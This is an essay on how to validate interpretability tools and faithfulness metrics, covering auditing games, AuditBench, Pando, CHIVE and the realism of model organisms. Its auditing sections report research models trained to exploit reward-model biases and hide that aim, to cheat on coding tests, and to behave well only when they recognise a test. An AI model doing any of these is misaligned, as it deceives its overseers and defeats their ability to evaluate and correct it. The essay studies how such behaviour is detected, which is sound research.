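Unlike agreement, disagreement between two metrics puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, even without ground truth. If every explanation is either faithful or not, one of the metrics is wrong whenever they give opposite results, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate of disagreement. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two metrics for explanations in words gave opposite results in 48 percent of cases on a dataset of commonsense questions, so their average accuracy can't be above 76 percent. If they are equally accurate and err independently, it is at most about 59 percent.

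Both figures assume that the metrics are meant to measure the same property. Campbell and Fiske gave three explanations for why two measures of a trait might disagree: neither measure is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. Shanklin and colleagues draw a similar distinction for faithfulness. Metrics may rest on rival ideas of what faithfulness is, make one general idea precise in different ways, or measure one fixed quantity with different errors. Convergence is a suitable test only in the last case, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness metrics is of the second kind. The disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency about OR was also of the second kind.

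*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about explanation methods. Two attributions that use different baselines or alter inputs differently compute different quantities, so their agreement would be surprising.

Two metrics may both be sound measures of something and still give their highest scores to different lists of reasons for refusing a loan. If the lender needs one list for the notice, at least one of the metrics is the wrong one for choosing it. Adding more metrics won't settle which, because that depends on what the lender is supposed to claim in the notice.

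This makes it hard to find metrics whose agreement is informative. The metrics should use different operations so that their errors are independent, but they should also measure the same property. In interpretability, the operation often helps define the property, as when zero ablation and resampling required different circuits in X-Proportion.

### Choosing metrics with different weaknesses

Agreement between metrics is most informative when they test the same claim by different methods and are known to fail in different ways. On Chanin's damaged SAEs, automated interpretation couldn't detect shuffled directions but RAVEL could, so good scores on both rule out a fault that automated interpretation alone would miss. Other faults can still go undetected, because SAEs with random parts scored nearly as well as trained ones on both metrics.

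For chains of thought, it is also useful to combine altering the text with altering the weights, because the two methods can fail for different reasons. Altering the text can fail because the model reacts to strange text, while altering the weights can fail because unlearning one step damages others. Sun and colleagues expect this damage in arithmetic, where the same numbers and operators recur throughout. A chain that scores as faithful under both methods has better support than one that passes the early answering and filler token tests, since both of those remove reasoning from the text.

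Researchers can also measure how much metrics' errors overlap by running several metrics on networks with known mechanisms and counting how often all of them are wrong. Geng and colleagues did nearly this, counting how often all three of their faithfulness scores ranked the worse circuit higher, but they used a behavior score, not a known mechanism, to decide which circuit was worse. Such a count can replace the guess about independence in the arithmetic, but only for models on which the metrics' errors overlap to the same extent.

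## Judging explanations by success on measurable tasks

Researchers who can't tell how far their metrics' errors overlap can stop scoring faithfulness and instead test whether an explanation helps someone with a task whose outcome anyone can check. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, argues for this approach.

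The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress mainly by how closely they reconstructed activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but seemed unrealistic, and although the scores improved, nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what an SAE can do. The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team then gave SAEs a lower priority.

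A Google DeepMind team now recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models in place of a goal they can't measure yet. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they were closer to the goal. One example is finding a small change to a prompt that stops an unwanted behavior. The team thinks even attempts to reverse-engineer a whole network should be judged by how much they help with tasks rather than by approximation error.

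One way to check a metric is to test whether the explanations it scores highest are the ones that help most on a task. The usual measure of help is uplift, which is how much better a person or agent does with a tool than without it. Measuring uplift doesn't require knowing the true explanation, because task success can be checked directly. But uplift depends heavily on what the person or agent could have done without the tool.

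### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior and other teams try to find it. A model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a known behavior. The model organism in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a chatbot's answers during training.

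Anthropic taught Haiku that reward models have 52 biases (all fictional), such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited others, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Anthropic also trained it never to admit this aim.

Three of the four auditing teams found the secret, and only those three could search a sample of the training data. One researcher on the fastest team found it in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one that led to the training documents about reward models. The SAE seemed to have revealed something hidden in the model.

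Anthropic then tried the same sentence in a search tool that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well. The SAE may therefore have succeeded only because the sentence and the documents were about similar things. The two methods gave different results in a harder case, where the model put chocolate in an omelette. A search based on the recipe found only other recipes, but the active SAE features included some about reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This intervention is much better evidence that the explanation is faithful than winning the game is.

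### AuditBench

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the secret can't repeat the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an agent that can start each audit afresh. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Each behavior appears in four models that differ in how they learned it and how they learned to conceal it.

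The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model it is auditing. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model checks whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The most successful tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the auditor had chosen, all without looking inside the model.

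| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

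The results for the five tools that use the model's internals depended on how the model was trained. Average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models with the weaker concealment training that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It stayed at about 34 percent for models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger concealment training, these tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

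Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a discrepancy they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text without a helper. In other runs the tool distracted the agent. Models adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

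The agent also missed good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the right answers only for the test cases. The SAE found relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and never discovered the cheating. Petri's reports on the increasingly peppy model described its growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

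A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output is false, because a better agent might have used the same SAE features to find the cheating. A high success rate is also hard to credit to the tool alone, since the raw-text method was useless to this agent until a helper model wrote the prompts.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

An auditor may also be able to get the information a tool provides just by asking the model. If the model will explain its decisions when asked in the right way, the tool can seem to provide uplift only because the auditor without it didn't ask. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls what each model reveals about itself.

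One of its three scenarios is buying a car. The model reads ten facts about a car (brand, color, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price) and answers yes or no. Its answers follow a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. For example, a tree that uses condition and price might accept a used car below $30,000 and a new car below $60,000.

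Zhong and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on such rules in three ways:

- With no explanation, the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- With a faithful explanation, it also learns to give the real reason, such as "yes, because the car is used and costs less than $30,000."
- With a misleading explanation, it gives the same answers but learns to justify them by another rule that uses different facts, such as color and number of seats.

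Zhong and colleagues made 20 models for each combination of 3 scenarios, 4 tree depths and 3 types of explanation, for a total of 720. Each model followed its rule at least 95 percent of the time. The rule gives the true answer to which facts matter, but it doesn't show how the network computes its decision. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that Gemma contains a decision tree.

In the test, GPT-5.1 receives ten random cars with the model's answers and, in most versions, one tool's output for those cars. It writes down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cars, and the score is how often its answers match the model's. The table gives average accuracy over all three scenarios. RelP (relevance patching) is a modified gradient method.

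| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The column for faithful explanations shows the confounder, because RelP has its largest lead over the ten examples alone there, at 6.4 points. Without the second row, researchers would have credited this lead to RelP's access to the model's internals, but the auditor could have done even better by asking the model for its reasons.

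### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add to what an auditor already has. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new car and Y the model's answer for that car. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

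The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information, measured in nats. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the stated reasons already determine every answer, I is zero and no tool can help. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The proof has three steps:

1. If the model will answer yes with probability p, the best predictor chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.
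2. If the tool's output changes p by some amount, this accuracy can rise by at most that amount.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the average change in p to the square root of half the mutual information.

A tool can add information without improving accuracy. Suppose p is 0.9, and the tool's output moves it to 0.85 for half the cars and 0.95 for the other half. The best guess is still yes for every car, and it is still right 90 percent of the time.

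The bound applies to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 is not the best possible predictor. One baseline is a simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. It never looks inside the model, yet it scored 77.1 percent with no explanation and 78.5 percent with misleading ones. In the misleading case, it nearly matched RelP and did slightly better than plain gradients. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree. Even so, the ten examples evidently contain information that GPT-5.1 didn't use, so some of the uplift from gradients may come from helping it use those examples better.

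The evidence that gradients identify the right facts is stronger. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts in each proposed rule matched those in the true rule (F1, where 100 is perfect). For models with no explanation, GPT-5.1 scored 61.6 without a tool and 78.4 with RelP, while the voting program scored 68.0.

They also compared the tools' raw scores with the hidden rules in 80 of the car models. Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in scores from RelP and 19 percent in those from plain gradients. For the SAE methods and the logit lens, which reads off a model's provisional predictions at intermediate layers, it accounted for at most about 2 percent. The logit lens scores depended much more on which fact was being scored. "Brand" might score higher than "color" whether or not the model used either.

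This comparison with the hidden rules doesn't depend on GPT-5.1's ability, so the tool-to-agent gap can't be the whole explanation for the SAEs' failure. The result is still specific to the tools tested, since the SAEs came from a ready-made collection for Gemma, and Zhong and colleagues had to shorten the circuit traces to fit GPT-5.1's input.

Pando's models could also provide the pairs of true and false explanations needed to measure a faithfulness metric's diagnosticity. The models with misleading explanations would be an especially good test, because a metric that scores explanations by their plausibility should fail on them.

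### Running the counterfactual

Researchers can check predictions about what an ordinary model will do, even though nobody has planted a rule in it. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior when its input changes. Researchers test the prediction by changing the input and running the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called CHIVE. The system looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real chatbot conversations, and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

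In one of these conversations, the language model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

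CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, true claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points and false claims from edits that changed it by at most 15. Another language model reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. In some versions it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations:

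- An SAE lists the active features with short descriptions.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text.

The table shows the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
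|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped Gemini, and two made it considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls.

Each tool changed Opus's verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims, usually from predicting that the edit would matter to predicting that it wouldn't. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that did matter and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but stated that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6 percent of the true claims.

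One of the failures involved a question about Twitch, a video streaming site. Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc," which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. Opus inferred from them that Gemma had chosen xqc because he is famous, and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations represented but still suggested the wrong cause.

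These results don't contradict Pando's, because CHIVE didn't test gradients. It also excluded any tool that intervenes on the model, since such a tool could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The best achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why similar tools had done better in auditing games. A planted behavior often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The causes of ordinary behavior are usually in the prompt already, as the names "max" and "min" were. How researchers train the model organism also affects how easy the planted behavior is to find.

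Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, not for deciding between them. Google DeepMind likewise considers SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things about a model. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behavior, including one where a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They gave two earlier Claude models a description of each behavior and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. The NLA may therefore have added little in these cases. It could still be valuable for searching thousands of conversations for behavior nobody has noticed.

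### False explanations that help and true ones that don't

Suppose a model rejects every car that costs more than $50,000, and someone explains that it rejects cars with more than 400 horsepower. If nearly all the expensive cars in the test are powerful, this false explanation predicts the model's decisions very well. Testing an expensive car with less than 400 horsepower would reveal the error. Success is therefore stronger evidence of faithfulness when the test separates features that usually occur together. Pando draws numbers such as price and horsepower evenly from their whole ranges, which should largely prevent this problem, and CHIVE tries to change one thing in a prompt at a time.

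Like implementation invariance, a test of predictions can't distinguish networks that give the same answers with different circuits, however carefully one chooses the inputs. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation and use "explanation" only for claims about behavior. Counterfactual simulatability can therefore help validate a metric for attributions, but validating a metric for circuits requires a task that involves intervening on the network's components.

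True explanations can also fail to help, as Pando shows. For rules with four facts and no stated explanation, RelP raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. A complete tree with four facts has 15 decision points, and a user who knows which facts matter still has to work out the conditions at each point from ten examples. Judging RelP by accuracy alone would therefore badly underestimate how much it had found.

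A true explanation may also be unnecessary for the task. If a car model's output already includes its real reasons, an equally accurate attribution adds little. Ranking explanations by uplift would then place the attribution low because it is redundant, although a faithfulness metric should score it highly. In CHIVE, too, the helpful hints in the NLA's output seem to have mostly repeated information already available to Opus in the conversation.

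Uplift is good evidence that an explanation contains something useful to a particular user, if the comparison controls for simpler sources of the same information. A lack of uplift is weaker evidence that the explanation isn't useful, since the cause can be the explanation, the user or the task.

### Whether usefulness is enough

One reply is that not knowing the true explanation doesn't matter, because people want explanations in order to use them. Google DeepMind argues in a companion post that interpretability can have a large impact without near-complete understanding. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first showed no misbehavior in Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this recognition.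 After they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

This is a strong case for partial understanding, but it still depends on some faithfulness. The 8 percent could mean that the model no longer recognized the tests and behaved as it normally would. It could also mean that subtracting the direction disturbed the model in some other way. Google DeepMind itself calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Anyone can measure the rate of misbehavior, but interpreting it requires a true account of what the intervention did. Boxo, writing about probes that detect deception, makes the general point that pragmatic tools only postpone the work of understanding the model from when people apply the tool to when they validate it.

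Critics also worry about how a focus on tasks affects research. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes understanding and moving a metric as separate scoreboards, where either score can rise without the other. If metrics alone decide which projects continue, work that reveals how models function may lose out to simpler methods that don't. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to Google DeepMind, defends the goal of fully understanding networks, partly because full understanding would make it much easier to figure out what is going on.

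The best argument for faithfulness is that a model can behave in ways the task doesn't test. Suppose one of the car models follows a simple rule about price, except that it rejects every nine-seater made in 2007. Pando's cars have 26 possible years and 8 possible numbers of seats, so about 1 car in 208 would fit. A test on 90 random cars would include no such car about 65 percent of the time. An explanation that left out the exception could then get a perfect score, and so could any tool that missed it. A larger test would find this exception, but not one that depends on a situation nobody thought to include.

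A model can also produce correct outputs through a faulty mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "el doctor." Spanish requires a choice of gender, so the translation is acceptable. But the model may have used the masculine as a grammatical default, or because it associates doctors with men. The output is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need a faithful explanation or many more translations to tell which.

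Google DeepMind acknowledges that a proxy task can go wrong in a similar way. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every lie that the model plans without writing it down. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the task could differ from the real goal, and to change the task when they find one. This works for differences that researchers can think of and test.

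Karvonen and colleagues point out that interpretability tools are most valuable for questions whose answers no other method can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody can measure uplift on such questions. Success on checkable questions is a reason to trust a tool on uncheckable ones only if both depend on the same kinds of facts about the model. Karvonen and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that they do, because many of their prompt edits depend on how the model interprets its input internally, for example when a sentence is ambiguous.

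## Deciding whether a result carries over to an ordinary trained model

Anyone who tests a metric on a network with a planted mechanism and then uses it on an ordinary model assumes that the two are alike in the ways that affect how well the metric works. Medical researchers make the same kind of assumption when they test a chemical on rats because they can't test it on people.

### The extrapolator's circle

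The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To justify extrapolating from rats to people, a researcher has to show that a chemical acts in the same way in both. Showing this seems to require knowing how it acts in people, but a researcher who already knew that wouldn't need the rats.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* points out a problem with assuming that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The less people know about the test case and the target, the fewer reasons they have to object, so extrapolation would be easiest to justify in the fields they understand least.

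Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which the researcher breaks the process into stages and compares only those where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. His main example is aflatoxins, which cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide without running a trial on people. They can also compare a late stage instead of earlier ones, if any important earlier difference would show up there.

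*Models and mechanisms*, the paper that proposed the method, requires any account of extrapolation from animals to humans to work even when the two differ in relevant ways and information about the human is limited. Interpretability researchers need an account that meets both requirements, because no built network closely resembles a large language model and nobody fully understands how such a model works.

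### Points to compare in a network

Three differences between built and ordinary networks seem likely to matter. Ordinary networks store overlapping features, so deleting one feature's direction partly deletes others. Unlike InterpBench's networks, they also perform many tasks, so a component irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. Finally, an ordinary network learns its mechanisms gradually from varied data, while a researcher usually plants a mechanism with short, concentrated training.

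Whether a difference between the built network and an ordinary trained model matters depends on the metric. A metric that uses gradients may fail if the built network has unusual gradients, but one that only replaces signals and measures the output depends on how later layers respond to the replacement, not directly on the gradients.

Researchers can compare some of these points on an ordinary model without knowing any of its mechanisms, by measuring the size of its gradients, its confidence in its answers, and how much each component's output varies between prompts. Comparative process tracing could therefore avoid the circular problem of having to know the model's mechanisms before deciding whether a result carries over to it. The method works less well for overlapping features, because nobody can count the features in a language model. Most of the evidence so far concerns how the network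 learned its mechanism.

### Traces of narrow finetuning

Many model organisms come from narrow finetuning, which trains a finished model further on data about a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 of them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others gave bad advice, played a guessing game with a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

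Minder and colleagues ran each finetuned model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The differences revealed the topic of the finetuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the differences were translated into words, 20 to 80 percent of the top words were relevant to that topic. The researchers also added the difference back into the model while it wrote a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model finetuned to express a love of cats wrote about a "cozy cat coffee", and one trained on risky financial advice gave investment tips.

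An agent based on GPT-5 used these results and up to five exchanges with the models to work out what the finetuning had been about. It identified the general topic for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without the activation differences identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because every finetuning document is about the same topic and the model can predict them better by always representing that topic. To test this, they took the direction in which the finetuned and original models' activations differ, and replaced the finetuned model's activation along it with the original model's. Predictions of the finetuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. In the third, Gemma, replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive, so the result for ordinary text is unclear.

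Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces, so if a tool does well on a narrowly finetuned model by detecting a topic present on every input, that success would not carry over to a chat model's ordinary behavior. It also wouldn't show that the tool can identify the mechanism behind a particular answer. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' explanation of why similar tools did better in auditing games than in CHIVE.

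Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent could reliably name the topic. However, Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well. A weaker behavior leaves less to detect, so a fair comparison has to hold the strength of the behavior constant.

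### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b, to have one of three harmless behaviors. Some treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Others favored Italian food, and the rest brought up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

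They used seven training methods. Six train a finished model on example conversations, on documents that convey the behavior, or on pairs of answers where the model should prefer one, which is called direct preference optimization (DPO). They used each type of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with slightly changed data. New or altered examples make up less than 2.5 percent of about 378,000 preference pairs, so the model learns the behavior alongside everything else.

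They also trained 96 "students" by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Each student started from the other base model than its teacher, so a Gemma student learned from an OLMo teacher and vice versa. (One student wrote incoherently and was left out.)

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often. The rates were roughly 30 percent for the cake facts, 12 percent for Italian food and 75 percent for submarines. They then applied four tools, each of which could compare a model with the version it came from:

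- An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, and another language model uses its answers to guess the behavior.
- Steering adds the average difference in activations to the model while it responds to unrelated prompts. A language model guesses the behavior from the responses, and another rates the guess from 1 to 5.
- The logit lens turns the difference into words, and the score is the total probability of relevant words among the top 100.
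- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from layer to layer.

The results depended heavily on the training method. The table gives the average accuracy of the guesses based on activation oracles.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
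| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of ordinary DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO also ranked last or second to last under steering for nearly every behavior and base model. The logit lens gave one clear exception, on Italian food. Students were also harder to read with the other tools, although Szablewski and colleagues tested only some of them that way.

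Small differences in how often the models showed the behavior don't explain this. The models were only loosely matched on Italian food, with rates among the Gemma models ranging from 9.2 to 14.7 percent. But the integrated version favored Italian food in 13.6 percent of responses, a higher rate than five of the other six, and was still among the hardest to read.

Few other patterns held. The ranking of training methods changed between behaviors, between tools and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Training on newly generated submarine data instead of adapted existing data made the behavior harder to detect, even with the same training method and rate. Mixing in unrelated data made oracles less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two and made little difference in four, whereas Minder and colleagues found a consistent reduction. Part of their reduction may have come from weaker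 behavior, especially in Llama, but the two studies also used different models and tools.

Random variation in training seems to be a minor factor. Three versions of the cake models, trained on the same data in different orders, gave similar scores. However, the tools were generally poor at detecting the cake behavior, so the scores had little room to vary.

These results are strong evidence against validating a tool on only one kind of model organism, but weaker evidence about which kind is most realistic, because a model organism can be hard to interpret without being realistic. The case for realism is stronger for integrated DPO than for distillation, since unwanted behaviors in real models can arise from a small part of a large dataset. Distillation takes little compute and produces difficult test cases, but the experiment doesn't show that student models acquire behaviors the way ordinary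 models do.

Someone choosing a metric also needs to know whether the ranking of tools changes, but the study provides little evidence on this because it scores the tools in different units. An accuracy of 16 percent for oracles can't be compared with a rating of 2 for steering. One comparison, between two kinds of oracle, uses the same scale. On Italian food, oracles given only the trained model's activations did about equally well whichever method had produced the model, while oracles given the difference from the original did much better on some models than on others. The advantage of using the difference therefore depends on how the researcher made the model.

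### Building models to several criteria

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to whether the behavior took hold and too little to what the training damaged. They propose three criteria:

- The model shows the behavior when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- It keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
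- Its reasoning and activations on unrelated prompts look like the original model's.

Existing model organisms often don't behave enough like ordinary trained models. In 80 of Pando's car models, ordinary conversation was 86 percent as good as the original model's. Their reasoning on math problems was also easy to tell from the original's, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Retraining them with DPO on the same hidden rules recovered much of the loss.

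Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They recommend DPO, followed by merging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

Setting q to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. In one model with an age bias, reducing q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning moved back toward the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to use.

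They advise against mixing in chat data, which made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, mixing raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 1.5 to 11 percent. Their unmixed models already had almost no readable traces for mixing to remove.

The criteria are useful for rejecting damaged models but less so for deciding whether a planted mechanism is realistic, because they measure similarity to a model that doesn't have the behavior at all. Merging scales down the planted change to the weights but otherwise keeps it the same. If the change stores the bias in a way that ordinary training never would, the merged model does too, though it is less damaged. Wang and colleagues call the criteria proxies for realism and warn that researchers could optimize for them too closely.

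### The easy-case argument

Researchers who work with built networks often accept that the networks are unrealistic but argue that they are an easy case, so a method that fails on them should also fail on an ordinary trained model, even if success doesn't carry over. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for InterpBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make it for SynthSAEBench.

The argument assumes that, on balance, the differences between the built network and the real one make the built network easier to interpret. Some evidence supports this. Gupta and colleagues saw signs that circuits were harder to find in their semi-synthetic networks than in the less realistic compiled ones, and Szablewski and colleagues' integrated models were harder to interpret than the usual kind.

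Other evidence suggests that less realistic models are not always easier to interpret, though this evidence is only correlational. When Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its success correlated with general knowledge (+0.76) and conversational quality (+0.61). In Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens detected more of the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy (+0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better conversational quality (−0.40).

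InterpBench provides a counterexample. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did badly there, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that the networks' very small gradients caused this. Small gradients can mislead a method that relies on a single gradient, as a simple case shows. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is an internal signal, and that replacing the signal changes z to −z.

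| Network | Change in z | True change in probability | Estimate from one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately confident | 1 to −1 | −0.46 | −0.39 |
| Extremely confident | 10 to −10 | −1.00 | −0.001 |

In the second network, the signal completely determines the answer, but the curve is so flat at z = 10 that the gradient there is almost zero. Averaging the gradient at ten points between 10 and −10 gives an estimate of −0.998. EAP with integrated gradients averages in this way, and on InterpBench it did about as well as ACDC, which replaces signals and measures the effect directly. This fits Gupta and colleagues' suspicion but doesn't prove it. Their explanation also requires the gradients to have shrunk unevenly, because EAP would have ranked the connections as before if all the gradients had shrunk by the same factor.

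EAP has done better on ordinary models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests circuit-finding methods on InterpBench and on GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), one form of EAP and another that uses integrated gradients are the benchmark's two best attribution methods. Someone who had rejected EAP for failing the easy case would have discarded a leading method.

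The comparison is limited because only InterpBench has known circuits. For the ordinary models, *MIB* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, which is itself a faithfulness metric. EAP may be good at finding circuits that score well on this metric but not at finding the true ones. Even so, the example shows that a method's failure on a built network needs an explanation before anyone assumes the method will fail on other networks.

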